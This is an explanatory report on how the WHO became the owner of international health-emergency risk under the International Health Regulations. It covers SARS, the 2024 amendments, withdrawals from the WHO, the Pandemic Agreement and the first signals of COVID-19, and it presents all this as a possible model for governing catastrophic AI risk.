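# The WHO as designated owner of health emergencies under the International Health Regulations, and its value as a model for AI risk

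## What a risk owner is, and how the WHO became one

The World Health Organization (WHO) is the United Nations agency for health. The International Health Regulations (2005) are binding rules on outbreaks and other health risks that can cross borders. They give the WHO the job of finding out about dangerous outbreaks, declaring international emergencies and advising states on how to respond. In risk management terms, the WHO is the designated owner of the risk of international health emergencies.

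The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022) defines a risk owner as a "person or entity with the accountability and authority to manage risk". Its text is identical to that of ISO 31073, the vocabulary that replaced ISO Guide 73. A risk owner needs both accountability and authority. A safety officer who must answer for accidents but cannot stop the production line does not own the risk of accidents, and neither does a manager who can stop the line but does not have to answer for accidents.

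The standard deals with risks faced by organizations, whose boards can appoint an owner. States have no board above them, so an international risk owner needs a mandate that states have agreed to. It must then learn of the danger, often from a government that would rather not report it, and judge how serious it is. It must direct others, because states control the hospitals and borders. It must also act with whatever staff and money it has, and answer for the result afterwards.

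Catastrophic AI risk is the risk that AI causes harm on a very large scale, through misuse or loss of human control. Such harm could cross borders while only one company or government knew about it at first, so people concerned about this risk ask who would act as the risk owner for AI. The WHO interests them because states have already given it a comparable job.

The WHO dates from 1948, when its Constitution came into force. Its member states meet every year as the World Health Assembly, which sets policy and can adopt regulations that bind every member that does not opt out in time. An elected Director-General heads the organization. For most of its history, though, the WHO owned little of the risk of epidemics.

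### Three diseases and the word of governments

The first international rules on epidemics were as much about trade as about health. Cholera swept Europe between 1830 and 1847, and each country imposed its own quarantine, so merchants faced different delays and costs in each one. European states held the first international sanitary conference in Paris in 1851 and adopted the first convention in 1892. *From International Sanitary Conventions to Global Health Security* (Fidler, 2005) describes the bargain in these treaties. States would tell one another about outbreaks of certain named diseases, and they would keep their measures against foreign ships and travelers within maximum limits that the treaties set and science could justify.

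The short list of diseases reflected the interests of the European and North American governments that drew it up. Cholera, plague and yellow fever all reached their countries from elsewhere, and they wanted protection from "Asiatic diseases" at the least cost to their own commerce. The main convention left out diseases long common in Europe until 1926, when typhus and smallpox were added.

States soon wanted a central office to pass on news of outbreaks, and they set up one for the Americas in 1902 and another, in principle for the world, in 1907. Neither office could make rules. Each change needed a new treaty, and by the end of the Second World War some important trading states had signed only obsolete conventions or none. The WHO's Constitution gave its Assembly the power to adopt regulations without a new treaty. The Assembly used this power in 1951 to adopt the International Sanitary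 Regulations, which replaced 12 earlier agreements and covered six diseases: cholera, plague, yellow fever, smallpox, typhus and relapsing fever. In 1969 the rules became the International Health Regulations. By 1981, when the Assembly removed smallpox after its eradication, the list was down to cholera, plague and yellow fever, the same three diseases as in 1851.

The old Regulations were almost useless for learning about outbreaks, because the WHO could act on news of one only if it came from the government concerned. Fidler finds only one exception up to that time. In 1970 the Director-General published information about cholera in Guinea, which Guinea had not reported, and admitted that the Regulations did not support doing so. Governments routinely broke the duty to notify, because a state that reported an outbreak could expect its neighbors to block its goods and travelers, often by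 more than the rules allowed. Reporting and restraint depended on each other, and nobody punished states that failed at either.

AIDS exposed a further gap, because it was not on the list of diseases that states had to report. When some countries began to demand AIDS-free certificates from travelers, the WHO argued that the Regulations forbade any health document they did not mention. Fidler considers the argument legally weak, and governments ignored it.

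In May 1995 the Assembly asked the Director-General to revise the Regulations. The target date for finishing slipped from 1998 to 1999, then to 2000, 2003 and 2004. A 1998 draft would have required states to report syndromes, such as acute respiratory syndrome, instead of named diseases, but field trials went badly and the WHO had dropped the idea by 2001. It turned to requiring states to report any health risk of urgent international concern, whatever the cause.

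In 1997, before the new rules were in place, the WHO set up an informal network to gather and check reports of outbreaks from any source, including news media, the internet and private organizations. In 2000 this became the Global Outbreak Alert and Response Network (GOARN), a partnership of health institutions that could also send experts into the field. Between January 1998 and March 2002 the WHO used the network to identify and investigate 538 outbreaks in 132 countries. The Assembly endorsed this kind of collaboration in 2001. WHO officials sometimes said the existing Regulations covered the work, but Fidler says they were wrong, because the Regulations did not authorize the WHO to use unofficial sources or collect reports on unlisted diseases.

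### SARS, 2002–2003

Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), a viral pneumonia, was new to medicine in 2002 and had no vaccine or specific treatment. GAO's *Emerging Infectious Diseases* (2004), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, gives the fullest account of how the WHO learned of it. The first known patient fell ill in Guangdong, a province of southern China, on 16 November 2002. A week later, at a workshop in Beijing, a participant from Guangdong told a WHO influenza expert about an outbreak that was killing patients and infecting hospital staff. On 27 November the Global Public Health Intelligence Network, a Canadian system that scans news reports, detected reports of a "flu outbreak" in China.

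So the WHO had two unofficial warnings within a fortnight. In mid-December it asked the Chinese government for more information, and the government replied that influenza activity was normal. On 23 January 2003 Guangdong's health authorities wrote a detailed report on how the disease spread and how to prevent it. They sent it to hospitals in the province, but not to the WHO or to neighboring Hong Kong. China announced the outbreak about two weeks later, when Guangdong had some 300 cases. China's national disease control center then wrongly identified the cause as Chlamydia, a bacterium.

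On 21 February a doctor from Guangdong who had treated some of the patients checked into the Metropole Hotel in Hong Kong. He infected at least 16 other people there, and travelers from the hotel carried the disease to Vietnam, Singapore and Toronto. Two days later a team of WHO experts arrived in Beijing. The authorities gave it little information and refused its repeated requests to go to Guangdong. The WHO got a clear report from Vietnam instead. On 28 February Carlo Urbani, a WHO doctor in Hanoi, notified the regional office in Manila of an unusual disease, which later killed him.

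The WHO issued a global alert on 12 March, more than fifteen weeks after the conversation in Beijing. GAO attributes the delay to both scientific uncertainty and China's lack of cooperation, which seems fair. Atypical pneumonia is common in Guangdong, and many of the early cases looked unconnected. Chinese officials also said that many cases in Beijing went unreported because the city had no system for collecting them from its hospitals, so not all the missing information was hidden on purpose. The WHO could have resolved much of the uncertainty by sending people to investigate, but it had no authority to insist on this. Vietnam let the WHO in early and had 63 cases. GAO thinks this cooperation may have helped, but one country's result is weak evidence because the disease spread in bursts and Vietnam may have been lucky.

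After the alert, the Director-General, Gro Harlem Brundtland, a doctor and former prime minister of Norway, acted quickly. On 15 March the WHO named the disease, published a case definition and told travelers which symptoms to watch for. On 27 March it recommended that airports screen passengers leaving affected areas. On 2 April it advised people to consider postponing all but essential travel to Hong Kong and Guangdong. According to PBS NewsHour's *Travel Warning Issued Due to Flu-Like Illness* (2003), the WHO had never before issued such advice because of a disease.

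The WHO's notice that day, *Severe acute respiratory syndrome* (2003), gave the reasons for the advice: cases in Hong Kong were still rising, the disease had spread beyond the hospitals, and visitors were still falling ill after they went home. More than 100 people in one Hong Kong tower block had caught it by a route nobody could yet explain. David Heymann, the WHO's head of communicable diseases, told The Independent that the advice was necessary "because we do not understand the disease completely".

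The Regulations did not provide for any of this. SARS was not one of the three diseases, and although the WHO's Constitution contains a general power to make recommendations, no rule specified when the Director-General could warn people against traveling to a member's territory, or on what evidence. The notice was addressed to travelers, not governments, so it needed no state's consent. It could still do a state great damage. Air traffic in the region fell by 40 to 50 percent in April and May, and estimates of the cost to Asian economies ranged from $11 billion to $18 billion. Fear of the disease would have caused much of that loss even without the WHO's advice.

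China allowed a WHO team into Guangdong on 2 April, the day the WHO issued its travel advice. The timing suggests that the advice influenced the decision but doesn't prove it, because the WHO, the US government and the international press had all been pressuring China for weeks. GAO credits the combined pressure from all three.

Later in April the WHO extended the advice to Beijing and Toronto, among other places, and UN News' *WHO extends travel warning to Beijing and Toronto* reported that it would review the advice in three weeks. Canada protested. On 29 April, well before that review was due, Brundtland withdrew the advice on Toronto. PBS NewsHour (2003) reported that she cited a fall in cases, 20 days without spread in the community and no new exported cases. Those may have been good reasons, but outsiders could not easily tell whether the WHO had acted on them or given in to an influential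 member. The WHO had begun to use the authority of a risk owner before anyone had worked out how it should account for doing so. Officials in Canada, Hong Kong and Taiwan complained to GAO's investigators that the evidence for the advice was weak, that they had no time to prepare for it and that the WHO did not explain how it issued or lifted such warnings.

The WHO also sent 115 specialists to the affected areas through GOARN, about two-thirds of them from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and its regional office arranged for 80 more. At the WHO's request, 13 laboratories in nine countries worked together and identified the virus within a month. The measures that stopped the outbreak were old ones that only governments and hospitals could carry out: finding patients early, isolating them, protecting hospital staff and quarantining close contacts.

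Brundtland lifted the advice on Hong Kong and Guangdong on 23 May, leaving six areas under a warning, all in mainland China or Taiwan (UN News, 2003). On 5 July, the WHO announced that all known person-to-person spread had stopped, according to the CDC. The WHO's *Summary of probable SARS cases with onset of illness* gives a final count of 8,096 probable cases, 1,706 of them in health care workers, and 774 deaths.

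### The practice becomes law

On 28 May 2003, during the outbreak, the Assembly backed the WHO's handling of it and told member states to give the revision priority. It also asked the Director-General to use informal sources and, where necessary, to send teams to outbreaks. The resolution was not binding, but through it governments approved the WHO's improvised practice before they negotiated over it. Fidler calls SARS the "tipping point" of the revision. A complete draft appeared in January 2004, and that November more than 500 delegates from over 150 states met to negotiate, but they needed two further sessions. The United States wanted a duty to hand over information and samples after a suspected biological, chemical or radiological attack, but Brazil and Iran opposed this. China and Taiwan disagreed over whether the rules would apply to Taiwan directly.

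The Assembly adopted the new Regulations on 23 May 2005, ten years after requesting them. They became binding on 15 June 2007 (*Protecting global health security through the International Health Regulations*).

Much of the new text seems to respond to the events in Guangdong. The WHO's *International Health Regulations (IHR 2005)* (2005) dropped the closed list and defined disease as any illness that could do significant harm, "irrespective of origin or source". A state must now notify the WHO within 24 hours of assessing an event that may be an international emergency, and an annex provides a flowchart, called the decision instrument, to help it judge whether an event qualifies. Article 9 allows the WHO to use reports from other sources, provided that it first seeks confirmation from the state concerned. Under Article 10, that state has 24 hours to reply and provide the information it has.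 If the state then refuses the WHO's offer of help, the WHO may share its own information with other states when the danger is great enough. The travel advice of 2003 also gained a legal basis in the temporary recommendations that the Director-General can issue after declaring an emergency.

Had these articles been in force in the winter of 2002, the informal reports of November would have given the WHO a legal right to an answer, and China's silence about the January report would have been a breach. But a government could still have replied within a day that influenza activity was normal. It could also have kept a WHO team waiting in the capital, because Article 10 provides only for an offer to collaborate. The 2004 draft was deliberately vague about whether the WHO needed consent to investigate, so that states could debate the question, and the text they adopted gives the WHO no right of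 entry. The Regulations define temporary recommendations as non-binding advice. A 1998 plan for compulsory arbitration, which would have let a state challenge unjustified restrictions on its trade and travel, had been dropped long before the final negotiations.

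## The legal mandate and how it binds states

The Regulations are binding law, but the WHO's Constitution did not require states to ratify them. Article 21 of the Constitution lets the World Health Assembly adopt regulations on a short list of technical subjects, including quarantine and other ways to stop disease crossing borders. Under Article 22, once members have been notified of their adoption, regulations come into force for all members except those that reject them or enter reservations before a deadline. A reservation lets a state accept the regulations but exempt itself from part of them.

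Under Article 22, a government that does nothing has accepted the rules. Most treaties bind only the states that ratify them once diplomats have agreed on a text, and ratification often follows a vote in parliament.

Rules take effect much faster when states can opt out than when they must ratify. An amendment to the WHO's Constitution needs a two-thirds vote in the Assembly, and then two-thirds of the members must accept it through their own constitutional procedures. According to United Nations treaty records, the Assembly adopted one such amendment, on the WHO's Executive Board, on 16 May 1998, and it came into force only on 15 September 2005. The latest amendments to the Regulations came into force in less than 16 months. The slower route has the advantage of binding every member once two-thirds have accepted the change, whereas a state that rejects a regulation can stay outside it indefinitely.

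When the Assembly adopted the Regulations in 2005, members had 18 months from the Director-General's notice to object, and the Regulations took effect 24 months after the notice. No member rejected them, but India and the United States entered reservations. India kept the right to treat a whole country as infected once that country had reported yellow fever. The United States accepted the Regulations only as far as its federal system allowed. If a duty fell to the states, the federal government would pass it on to them with "a favorable recommendation".

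Iran objected that the American reservation let the US government evade its duties. A reservation stands unless a third of the states object and the Assembly then votes it down, so a single objection has little effect. The European Union's members declared only that they understood the reservation not to call American obligations into question.

States outside the WHO can also join the Regulations by notifying the Director-General. The Holy See and Liechtenstein did so, and Palestine's accession in December 2025 brought the number of States Parties to 197.

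### What the rules cover

The Regulations still balance health protection against trade. The WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) sets out the current text. Article 2 gives the purpose as preventing, preparing for and responding to the international spread of disease. States and the WHO are to do this in ways "commensurate with and restricted to public health risks", and to avoid "unnecessary interference with international traffic and trade". Article 2 gives no test for what is "unnecessary", so a government that closes its border and the country on the other side can disagree about whether the closure was justified.

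Article 3 recognizes the sovereign right of states to make their own health laws and adds that in doing so they "should" uphold the purpose of the Regulations. Elsewhere, the Regulations use "shall" for firm duties.

The Regulations define disease without regard to its source, so they can cover a chemical leak or a radiation accident as well as a virus. An "event" includes any occurrence that creates a potential for disease, which means a state may have to report a danger, such as a shipment of poisoned food, before anyone falls ill.

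The WHO shares ownership of some of these risks with other organizations. If a report concerns radiation, the WHO must immediately notify the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear body. Where another organization has the main responsibility for an event, the WHO coordinates with it. An international emergency must also, by definition, pose a risk to other states through the spread of disease, which would exclude a chemical accident with purely local effects.

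Whether states must report deliberate attacks was more contentious. When it accepted the Regulations, the United States recorded its understanding that states must report possible emergencies whether the release of a biological, chemical or radioactive material was natural, accidental or deliberate. Iran replied that most states in the negotiations had refused to write this into the text. The American reading fits the words better, since the definition of disease excludes no source, but a government reluctant to report could cite the negotiators' refusal. The United States also made an exception for itself, declaring that it would not consider it practicable to report a health risk abroad if doing so would undermine its military operations.

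### Duties without penalties

A state that hides an outbreak breaks international law, but the Regulations set no penalty for the breach. The WHO cannot fine the state or restrict its trade, and it needs the government's consent to send inspectors. The 2024 amendments kept that consent requirement. They changed the original wording so that the WHO "should", rather than "may", share its information with other states if a government refuses help in a serious case.

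The Assembly can suspend the vote of a member that does not pay its dues, and in May 2026 it moved to do this to the United States. The Regulations contain no similar penalty for a member that conceals an epidemic.

Article 56 sets out how states can settle disputes with one another over the Regulations. They must first try negotiation, mediation or similar means. If that fails, they may agree to refer the dispute to the Director-General, who must try to resolve it but cannot impose a settlement. Binding arbitration is available only if both states have accepted it, either for all disputes or for the one at hand. A government that expects to lose can therefore avoid arbitration by withholding its consent.

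A dispute between a state and the WHO itself goes to the Assembly, where the state normally has a vote and the other voters are governments that may one day be in the same position. The Holy See, which is not a member and has no vote, entered a reservation in 2025 to keep its disputes over the new amendments out of the Assembly.

During negotiations over the 2024 amendments, the United States and the European Union pressed for a body that would closely examine whether states were complying. The African states wanted a more political forum, and the compromise was closer to their model. A new committee of all States Parties will meet at least once every two years to help them carry out the Regulations. Its mandate is "facilitative and consultative in nature only", and it must work in a non-punitive way.

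The Regulations' binding status mainly gives the WHO a right to an answer when it asks a government about an outbreak. If the government refuses, other states can hold that against it. The value of this right depends on how much the government minds being seen to break the rules.

### The amendments of 2024

The United States did more than any other country to start the revision that it later rejected. In January 2022 it proposed a broad package of amendments to fix weaknesses that COVID-19 had exposed. That May the Assembly could agree only on a faster timetable for future amendments. States would have 10 months instead of 18 to reject an amendment, and amendments would take effect after 12 months instead of 24.

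The Assembly also opened a general revision, which attracted more than 300 proposals. Many developing countries wanted better access to vaccines and medicines, and a new fund to help them meet their obligations. On 1 June 2024, the Assembly adopted a much smaller set of changes by consensus. The Director-General notified states on 19 September, after officials had made the six language versions match. The amendments came into force on 19 September 2025.

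Amendments to the Regulations added a higher level of alert, the pandemic emergency, for the worst outbreaks of communicable disease. Each state must now have a national authority to coordinate its work under the Regulations. The WHO must help states get access to vaccines, medicines and other health products in an emergency. Developing countries did not get the fund they wanted, but the amendments set up a mechanism to coordinate existing sources of money and seek new ones.

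By November 2025, eleven states had rejected the amendments. Austria, Brazil, Canada, the Czech Republic, Germany, the Netherlands and the Philippines did so because their laws required domestic approval, in most cases by parliament, and they could not complete it in time. These seven did not object to the content. Germany wrote that it greatly regretted having to reject the amendments, and Brazil said that its government had already begun to prepare for the changes while it waited for Congress. All seven can withdraw their rejections whenever they are ready.

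The Article 22 procedure was designed to avoid ratification, but it removes the need for parliamentary approval only under international law. It cannot remove that requirement from a country's constitution. The shorter deadline, meant to speed up the process, made this conflict worse. Slovakia anticipated the problem in 2023, when it rejected the new timetable, arguing that governments would need longer to examine complex amendments.

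Eight other states, including France, Ireland and South Africa, accepted the amendments but asked for up to a year more to adjust their laws and administration. Switzerland accepted with a reservation about the duty to address misinformation, citing freedom of expression. Governments that accept or stay silent have not always studied the text closely. In its letter of support, Algeria welcomed an early warning stage before the declaration of an emergency, a proposal the negotiators had dropped.

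The other four rejections look political. Argentina cited legal, institutional and budgetary implications, Israel referred to "current circumstances", and Italy gave no reason in its letter. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) explained the American decision in *The United States Rejects Amendments to International Health Regulations* (2025), claiming that the amended Regulations would let the WHO order global lockdowns and travel restrictions. This is wrong, because the WHO's recommendations are still only advice under the amended text.

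The rejections have left different states under different versions of the Regulations. In November 2025 the position was as follows.

| States | Version in force |
|---|---|
| Most States Parties | The text as amended in 2022 and 2024 |
| Argentina, Austria, Brazil, Canada, Czech Republic, Germany, Israel, Italy, Philippines, United States | The older text, with the shorter deadlines of 2022 |
| Netherlands | The older text, with the original deadlines |
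| Iran, New Zealand, Slovakia | The older text, with the original deadlines; the 2024 amendments due to apply from 19 September 2026 unless rejected by 19 March 2026 |

These differences could cause confusion in a severe pandemic. The Director-General might declare a pandemic emergency, a category that some large countries have not accepted. Because every pandemic emergency is also an international emergency, those countries would still have to treat it as one, but the amendments' new duties would not apply to them. It is also unclear whether states that rejected the amendments can sit on the new committee, which is open to "all States Parties".

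### Leaving the WHO

The Regulations give states the right to reject an amendment. Leaving the WHO is harder to justify in law, because its Constitution has no withdrawal clause. The drafters left one out because they wanted an organization that fights disease to include every country.

The United States joined the WHO with a special right to leave on one year's notice, provided that it met its financial obligations for the current year. Congress reserved this right when it approved membership in 1948, and the WHO accepted the condition. President Donald Trump announced the withdrawal on 20 January 2025. The government declared it complete on 22 January 2026, by which time it had stopped funding the WHO and recalled its staff. It blamed the WHO's handling of COVID-19, a failure to reform and a lack of independence from the political influence of member states (CDC, *United States Completes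 WHO Withdrawal*, 2026).

The United States owed the WHO $260.6 million in dues for 2024 and 2025, according to *Stars and Stripes No Longer Flying at WHO* (Fletcher, 2026). The Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, argued in a report to member states that they did not have to treat the US withdrawal as legally binding until the country paid.

Member states were reluctant to rule on this. AFP's *WHO assembly to decide on US withdrawal in May* (2026) reports that the WHO's 34-member Executive Board could have advised the Assembly in February 2026 but avoided the subject, and that only Israel spoke about the American departure. In May, the Assembly moved to suspend American voting rights by 2027, which suggests that it still regarded the United States as a member, because a former member would have no voting rights to suspend.

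Whether the Regulations still bind the United States depends partly on whether its withdrawal from the WHO took effect, which is unresolved. If the withdrawal is incomplete, the country remains a member and the older text still applies to it. If the withdrawal took effect, the Regulations do not give a direct answer. Article 22 of the WHO Constitution imposes regulations on "Members", so a former member could argue that its duties ended when it left. But states outside the WHO can be parties to the Regulations, and none of the final articles ends a state's obligations when its membership ends. Article 64 of the Regulations allows a non-member to withdraw from them on six months' notice, which suggests that leaving the WHO is not enough to end those obligations.

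In July 2025 the American government warned that the amendments would become binding regardless of its withdrawal from the WHO. This is only weak evidence that the Regulations bind a state after it leaves, because the United States was still a member and the amendments were due to take effect before its notice period ended. The case that the older Regulations still bind the United States seems stronger than the case that they don't. The question matters less in practice than it should, because nobody can compel a state to comply.

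Argentina gave notice of withdrawal in March 2025, though it had not reserved a right to leave. Tedros advised that the notice should not take effect unless the Assembly departed from its past approach. Think Global Health's *Argentina, the WHO, and an Exit Door That Doesn't Exist* describes a draft decision, proposed by Argentina and co-sponsored by Israel, to acknowledge the withdrawal as effective from 17 March 2026. Accepting the withdrawal would have given every other member a way to leave.

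On 22 May 2026 the Assembly avoided deciding whether to recognize Argentina's withdrawal from the WHO. Paraguay had asked it to recognize the exit, while a group led by Norway wanted the matter left vague. The two sides agreed on a compromise only after a day of negotiation (Sassmannshausen, 2026, *World Health Assembly Declines to Recognize Argentina’s Withdrawal From WHO*). The Assembly took note of Argentina's communication and decided that "no further action at this stage is desirable" (WHO, *Member States establish joint process to support reforms of global health architecture*).

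In taking note of the letter, the Assembly only recorded its arrival and declined to go further. The Petrie-Flom Center's *Making Argentina Less Safe* (2026) describes this as a formal acknowledgment of the withdrawal, which the wording does not support. Gian Luca Burci, a former WHO legal counsel, told Sassmannshausen that the United Nations would probably keep listing both Argentina and the United States as members.

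This vagueness has a precedent from 1949 and 1950, when the Soviet Union and six allied governments gave notice that they were leaving. The WHO refused to accept their departure and treated them as "inactive members", according to Health Policy Watch's *World Health Assembly to Suspend USA’s Voting Rights, Retains Iran’s*. All seven were back by 1956, and paid only a symbolic amount for the years they had missed. Leaving their status unresolved made their return easy, but until an absent state returns, nobody can be sure which duties it still accepts.

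### The Pandemic Agreement

After COVID-19, the WHO's members also negotiated a separate treaty, the Pandemic Agreement, which the Assembly adopted on 20 May 2025. The WHO describes it as legally binding. Unlike the Regulations, it will bind only the states that ratify it, and it cannot come into force until 60 have done so.

The Agreement relies on emergency declarations made under the Regulations, which would trigger some of its own duties, and does not give the Director-General a second power to declare emergencies. It would add rules on matters that the Regulations cover in little detail, above all the exchange of pathogens for vaccines and medicines. The Regulations require states to report information about an outbreak, including laboratory results where possible, but do not explicitly require them to hand over samples of the virus. Developing countries have been unwilling to accept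 such a requirement without a firm promise of a share in the products made from their samples.

The Assembly left the details of this exchange to an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS). States cannot sign the Agreement until the Assembly adopts the annex. Negotiators did not finish it by the May 2026 Assembly, which gave them another year.

*PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) describes two rival models considered in July, one from the African states and one from the European Union. Both would use a network of laboratories coordinated by the WHO, existing databases of genetic sequences, and binding contracts. They differ over where samples and data should be kept, who may use them and on what terms, and when a user would owe something in return.

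States disagree in particular over the contracts. In December 2025, more than 80 states, mostly African and other developing countries, proposed draft standard contracts. Under the alternative, the annex would set only minimum requirements and the WHO would negotiate with each manufacturer afterwards. Standard contracts would settle more of the terms before an emergency, while governments with outbreaks still have samples to bargain with. Individual negotiation would give the WHO more room to adapt to each company but leave developing countries less certain of what they would receive.

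Progress remained slow in the autumn. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, reports that a September meeting ended without consensus on which pathogens the system should cover or on the role of laboratories and databases. Delegates nonetheless told the Third World Network, the advocacy group Ramakrishnan writes for, that positions were converging. After another round in November, governments repeated their aim of finishing in time for the May 2027 Assembly, according to the WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). Until they finish the annex, the Agreement cannot open for signature, and the WHO's legal authority in an outbreak still comes from the Regulations.

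## How the WHO learns of an outbreak, and the case of COVID-19

The WHO has no clinics of its own to detect outbreaks, so it depends on doctors to tell their governments about unusual illness and on those governments to tell the WHO. When a government does not do so, the WHO has to rely on news reports, laboratories and other countries. Articles 4 to 11 of the Regulations cover both situations, and COVID-19 tested most of these articles within a month.

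### From a clinic to Geneva

Annex 1 of the International Health Regulations (2005) lists what a state must be able to do at each level of its health system. Local clinics and health workers must be able to spot "disease or death above expected levels" for the time and place, and report it immediately to the next level up. Their report should include the symptoms, any laboratory results, and the numbers of cases and deaths. A district or provincial office then checks the report. If the event looks urgent, because it is doing serious harm or is unusual and likely to spread, the office must tell the national authorities, who have 48 hours to assess it.

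If a state concludes that an event may be an international emergency, it must notify the WHO within 24 hours. The notification goes through the National Focal Point, an office in each country that the WHO must be able to reach at any time. The focal point also collects information from hospitals, border posts and government departments, and passes information from the WHO back to them. The WHO has its own contact points in Geneva or its regional offices.

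The Regulations do not give a focal point the power to decide what to report. Its staff may have to wait for a minister's approval even when they are certain that an event is notifiable.

| Step | Who must act | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Report unusual illness or deaths to the next level | Clinics and local health workers | Immediately |
| Assess an urgent event | National authorities | 48 hours |
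| Notify the WHO | The state, through its focal point | 24 hours after the assessment |
| Answer a WHO request to verify a report | The state concerned | 24 hours |
| Tell the WHO about a danger abroad, on evidence such as an imported case | Any other state | 24 hours, "as far as practicable" |

These limits leave room for delay. The 24 hours for notification start when a government finishes assessing an event, so a government that is still assessing is not yet late. The 48-hour limit for assessment appears in a list of abilities that states must build, so it is hard to say that one slow assessment breaks the rules. No fixed limit applies to the days or weeks before a doctor realizes that several patients have the same unfamiliar disease.

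After notification, the state must keep sending the WHO timely and detailed information, including laboratory results where possible, and say what help it needs.

### The decision instrument

National officials use the flowchart in Annex 2 to decide whether to notify the WHO. A single case of smallpox, polio caused by the wild virus, human influenza of a new subtype, or SARS requires notification. Officials must always work through four questions for a second group of diseases, which includes cholera, pneumonic plague, yellow fever and Ebola, and for any other event that might concern other countries, even if its cause is unknown.

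1. Is the public health impact of the event serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk of restrictions on international travel or trade?

If the answer to any two of the questions is yes, the state must notify the WHO. Otherwise it need not do so yet, but should reassess the event when it learns more. A government may want to hide an outbreak because it fears that other countries will block its trade, but under the fourth question in Annex 2, that risk counts toward a duty to report.

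Suppose a hospital in a mining town near a border admits nine people within ten days, all vomiting, confused and short of breath. Three die, and tests for the usual infections are negative. On Monday morning, the district office confirms that this is far above normal and informs the health ministry, which has 48 hours to assess the event. The impact is serious because three of the nine patients died, and the event is unusual because the cause is unknown. Meeting these two criteria is enough to require notification, so the ministry does not have to determine whether the illness could cross the border. If the ministry finishes its assessment on Wednesday morning, its focal point must notify the WHO by Thursday morning.

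Suppose that on Tuesday a laboratory finds methanol in the patients' blood, and the police trace all nine cases to home-distilled spirit from one bar. If such poisonings are familiar in the region and the police have seized the whole batch, only the first answer is still yes, and the ministry has no duty to notify the WHO. But if a trader has already driven some bottles across the border, the third answer is also yes, and the ministry must notify the WHO.

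The decision is hardest on Monday, before the laboratory has reported. A cautious official would call the event unusual because its cause is unknown, while another might wait for the results before deciding. Article 8 lets a state consult the WHO about an event when it has too little information to complete the flowchart.

### Reports from other sources

Since the reforms that followed SARS, the WHO has not had to wait for governments to report an outbreak, and it now usually hears of outbreaks from other sources. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response's *Second report on progress* (2021) says that a growing majority of alerts reach the WHO through news or social media. Tedros set up the Panel at the Assembly's request to examine the response to COVID-19. The report notes that fewer than a billion people had any internet access during the SARS outbreak, whereas some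 3.8 billion had mobile internet by 2019.

The WHO tracked 1,483 epidemic events in 172 countries between 2011 and 2018, or about 185 a year. It looks for early signs of epidemics with a system called Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources, which scans published reports from around the world.

When the WHO asks a government to verify a report, it must say which report it means. The government can meet the 24-hour limit by acknowledging the request and sharing whatever information is available, so a government that claims to know little can answer briefly. The WHO may keep the source of a report confidential only where this is "duly justified", so a doctor who contacts it privately has to trust the WHO's judgment.

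The WHO also learns of outbreaks from other countries. A state that finds an imported case, or contaminated goods from abroad, should tell the WHO within 24 hours as far as practicable. If an outbreak spreads by air travel, the WHO may therefore hear of it from a government that has no reason to hide it.

Under Article 11, the WHO generally may not give all other states the information a government provides in a notification or consultation unless that government agrees. The exceptions include a declared emergency, confirmed international spread, and evidence that the state lacks the capacity to contain the disease. The restriction does not cover reports the WHO finds in the press. The rule encourages governments to report because they keep some control over what they disclose, but it can also delay the release of information the WHO already has to neighboring countries.

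Article 10 has another gap. The WHO's right to share information depends on a government refusing to cooperate, and a government that answers every message, agrees to cooperate and then supplies very little has not clearly refused.

### How quickly outbreaks come to light

*Investigating the barriers and enablers to outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region*, the plan for a study of reporting delays, distinguishes two requirements for timely reporting: a state must be able to detect an outbreak and pass the news up to the national level, and it must then be willing to tell other countries. More laboratories would help a state detect outbreaks but do little to make it more willing to report them.

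*Global capacity for emerging infectious disease detection* (Chan, Brewer, Madoff and colleagues, 2010) used outbreaks announced in the WHO's Disease Outbreak News between 1996 and 2009 to measure whether detection was improving. It compared the estimated start of each outbreak with the dates of its discovery and first public report. In its statistical model, the rate at which outbreaks were discovered rose by 7.3 percent a year, and the rate at which they became public rose by 6.2 percent a year. The Western Pacific, which includes China, was the only WHO region with a statistically significant improvement in discovery.

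The result is encouraging, but it provides little evidence about the effect of the Regulations, which were in force for less than three of the 14 years. The spread of the internet could explain much of the trend. The sample also leaves out outbreaks that the WHO never announced, including any that governments successfully concealed.

### COVID-19: the first signals

The Independent Panel drew up a detailed chronology of the first months of COVID-19 from published studies, government submissions, interviews in China and elsewhere, and the WHO's internal documents and correspondence. In its main report, *COVID-19* (2021), the Panel warns that its judgments benefit from hindsight.

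Later tests identified 41 cases of COVID-19 among patients admitted to hospitals in Wuhan, a city in central China, between 16 December 2019 and 2 January 2020. On 24 December, doctors there sent a private laboratory a sample from a patient whose pneumonia was not responding to the usual treatment. Commercial sequencing of samples from Wuhan that month found signs of a new coronavirus similar to the one that causes SARS.

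Many, but not all, of the patients had been to the Huanan Seafood Market. A woman treated on 26 December had visited it. Her husband and son had not, but chest scans taken soon afterwards showed that they had the same pattern of disease. A disease that spread between people would produce such a cluster, but one family is weak evidence because all three could have been infected by another source. The Panel considers that by the end of December there were signs that human-to-human transmission was likely, but no definitive evidence of it.

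On 30 December the city's health commission sent hospitals two urgent notices about pneumonia of unknown cause linked to the market. A Chinese business publication, Finance Sina, reported on one of the notices the next morning. From there the news reached the WHO by three routes on the same day:

- Taiwan's disease control center saw the media reports and emailed the WHO through the reporting system of the Regulations to ask for more information.
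- ProMED, a website that publishes outbreak reports, posted a machine translation of the article, and the WHO's scanning system picked it up and alerted headquarters.
- The WHO's office in China noticed a public bulletin, issued by the Wuhan commission that afternoon, which described 27 cases, and informed the regional office in Manila.

None of these was a notification from the Chinese government under Article 6. The unofficial route worked as its designers had hoped after SARS, because the WHO learned of the outbreak within about a day of the first notice to hospitals.

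### Verification and the genome

The regional office asked China for more information on 1 January, and on 3 January it requested verification under Article 10. That day, officials from China's National Health Commission briefed the WHO's Beijing office and gave it initial information on 44 cases. The WHO posted about the outbreak on Twitter on 4 January. On 5 January it alerted all governments through its confidential information system and published its first public notice.

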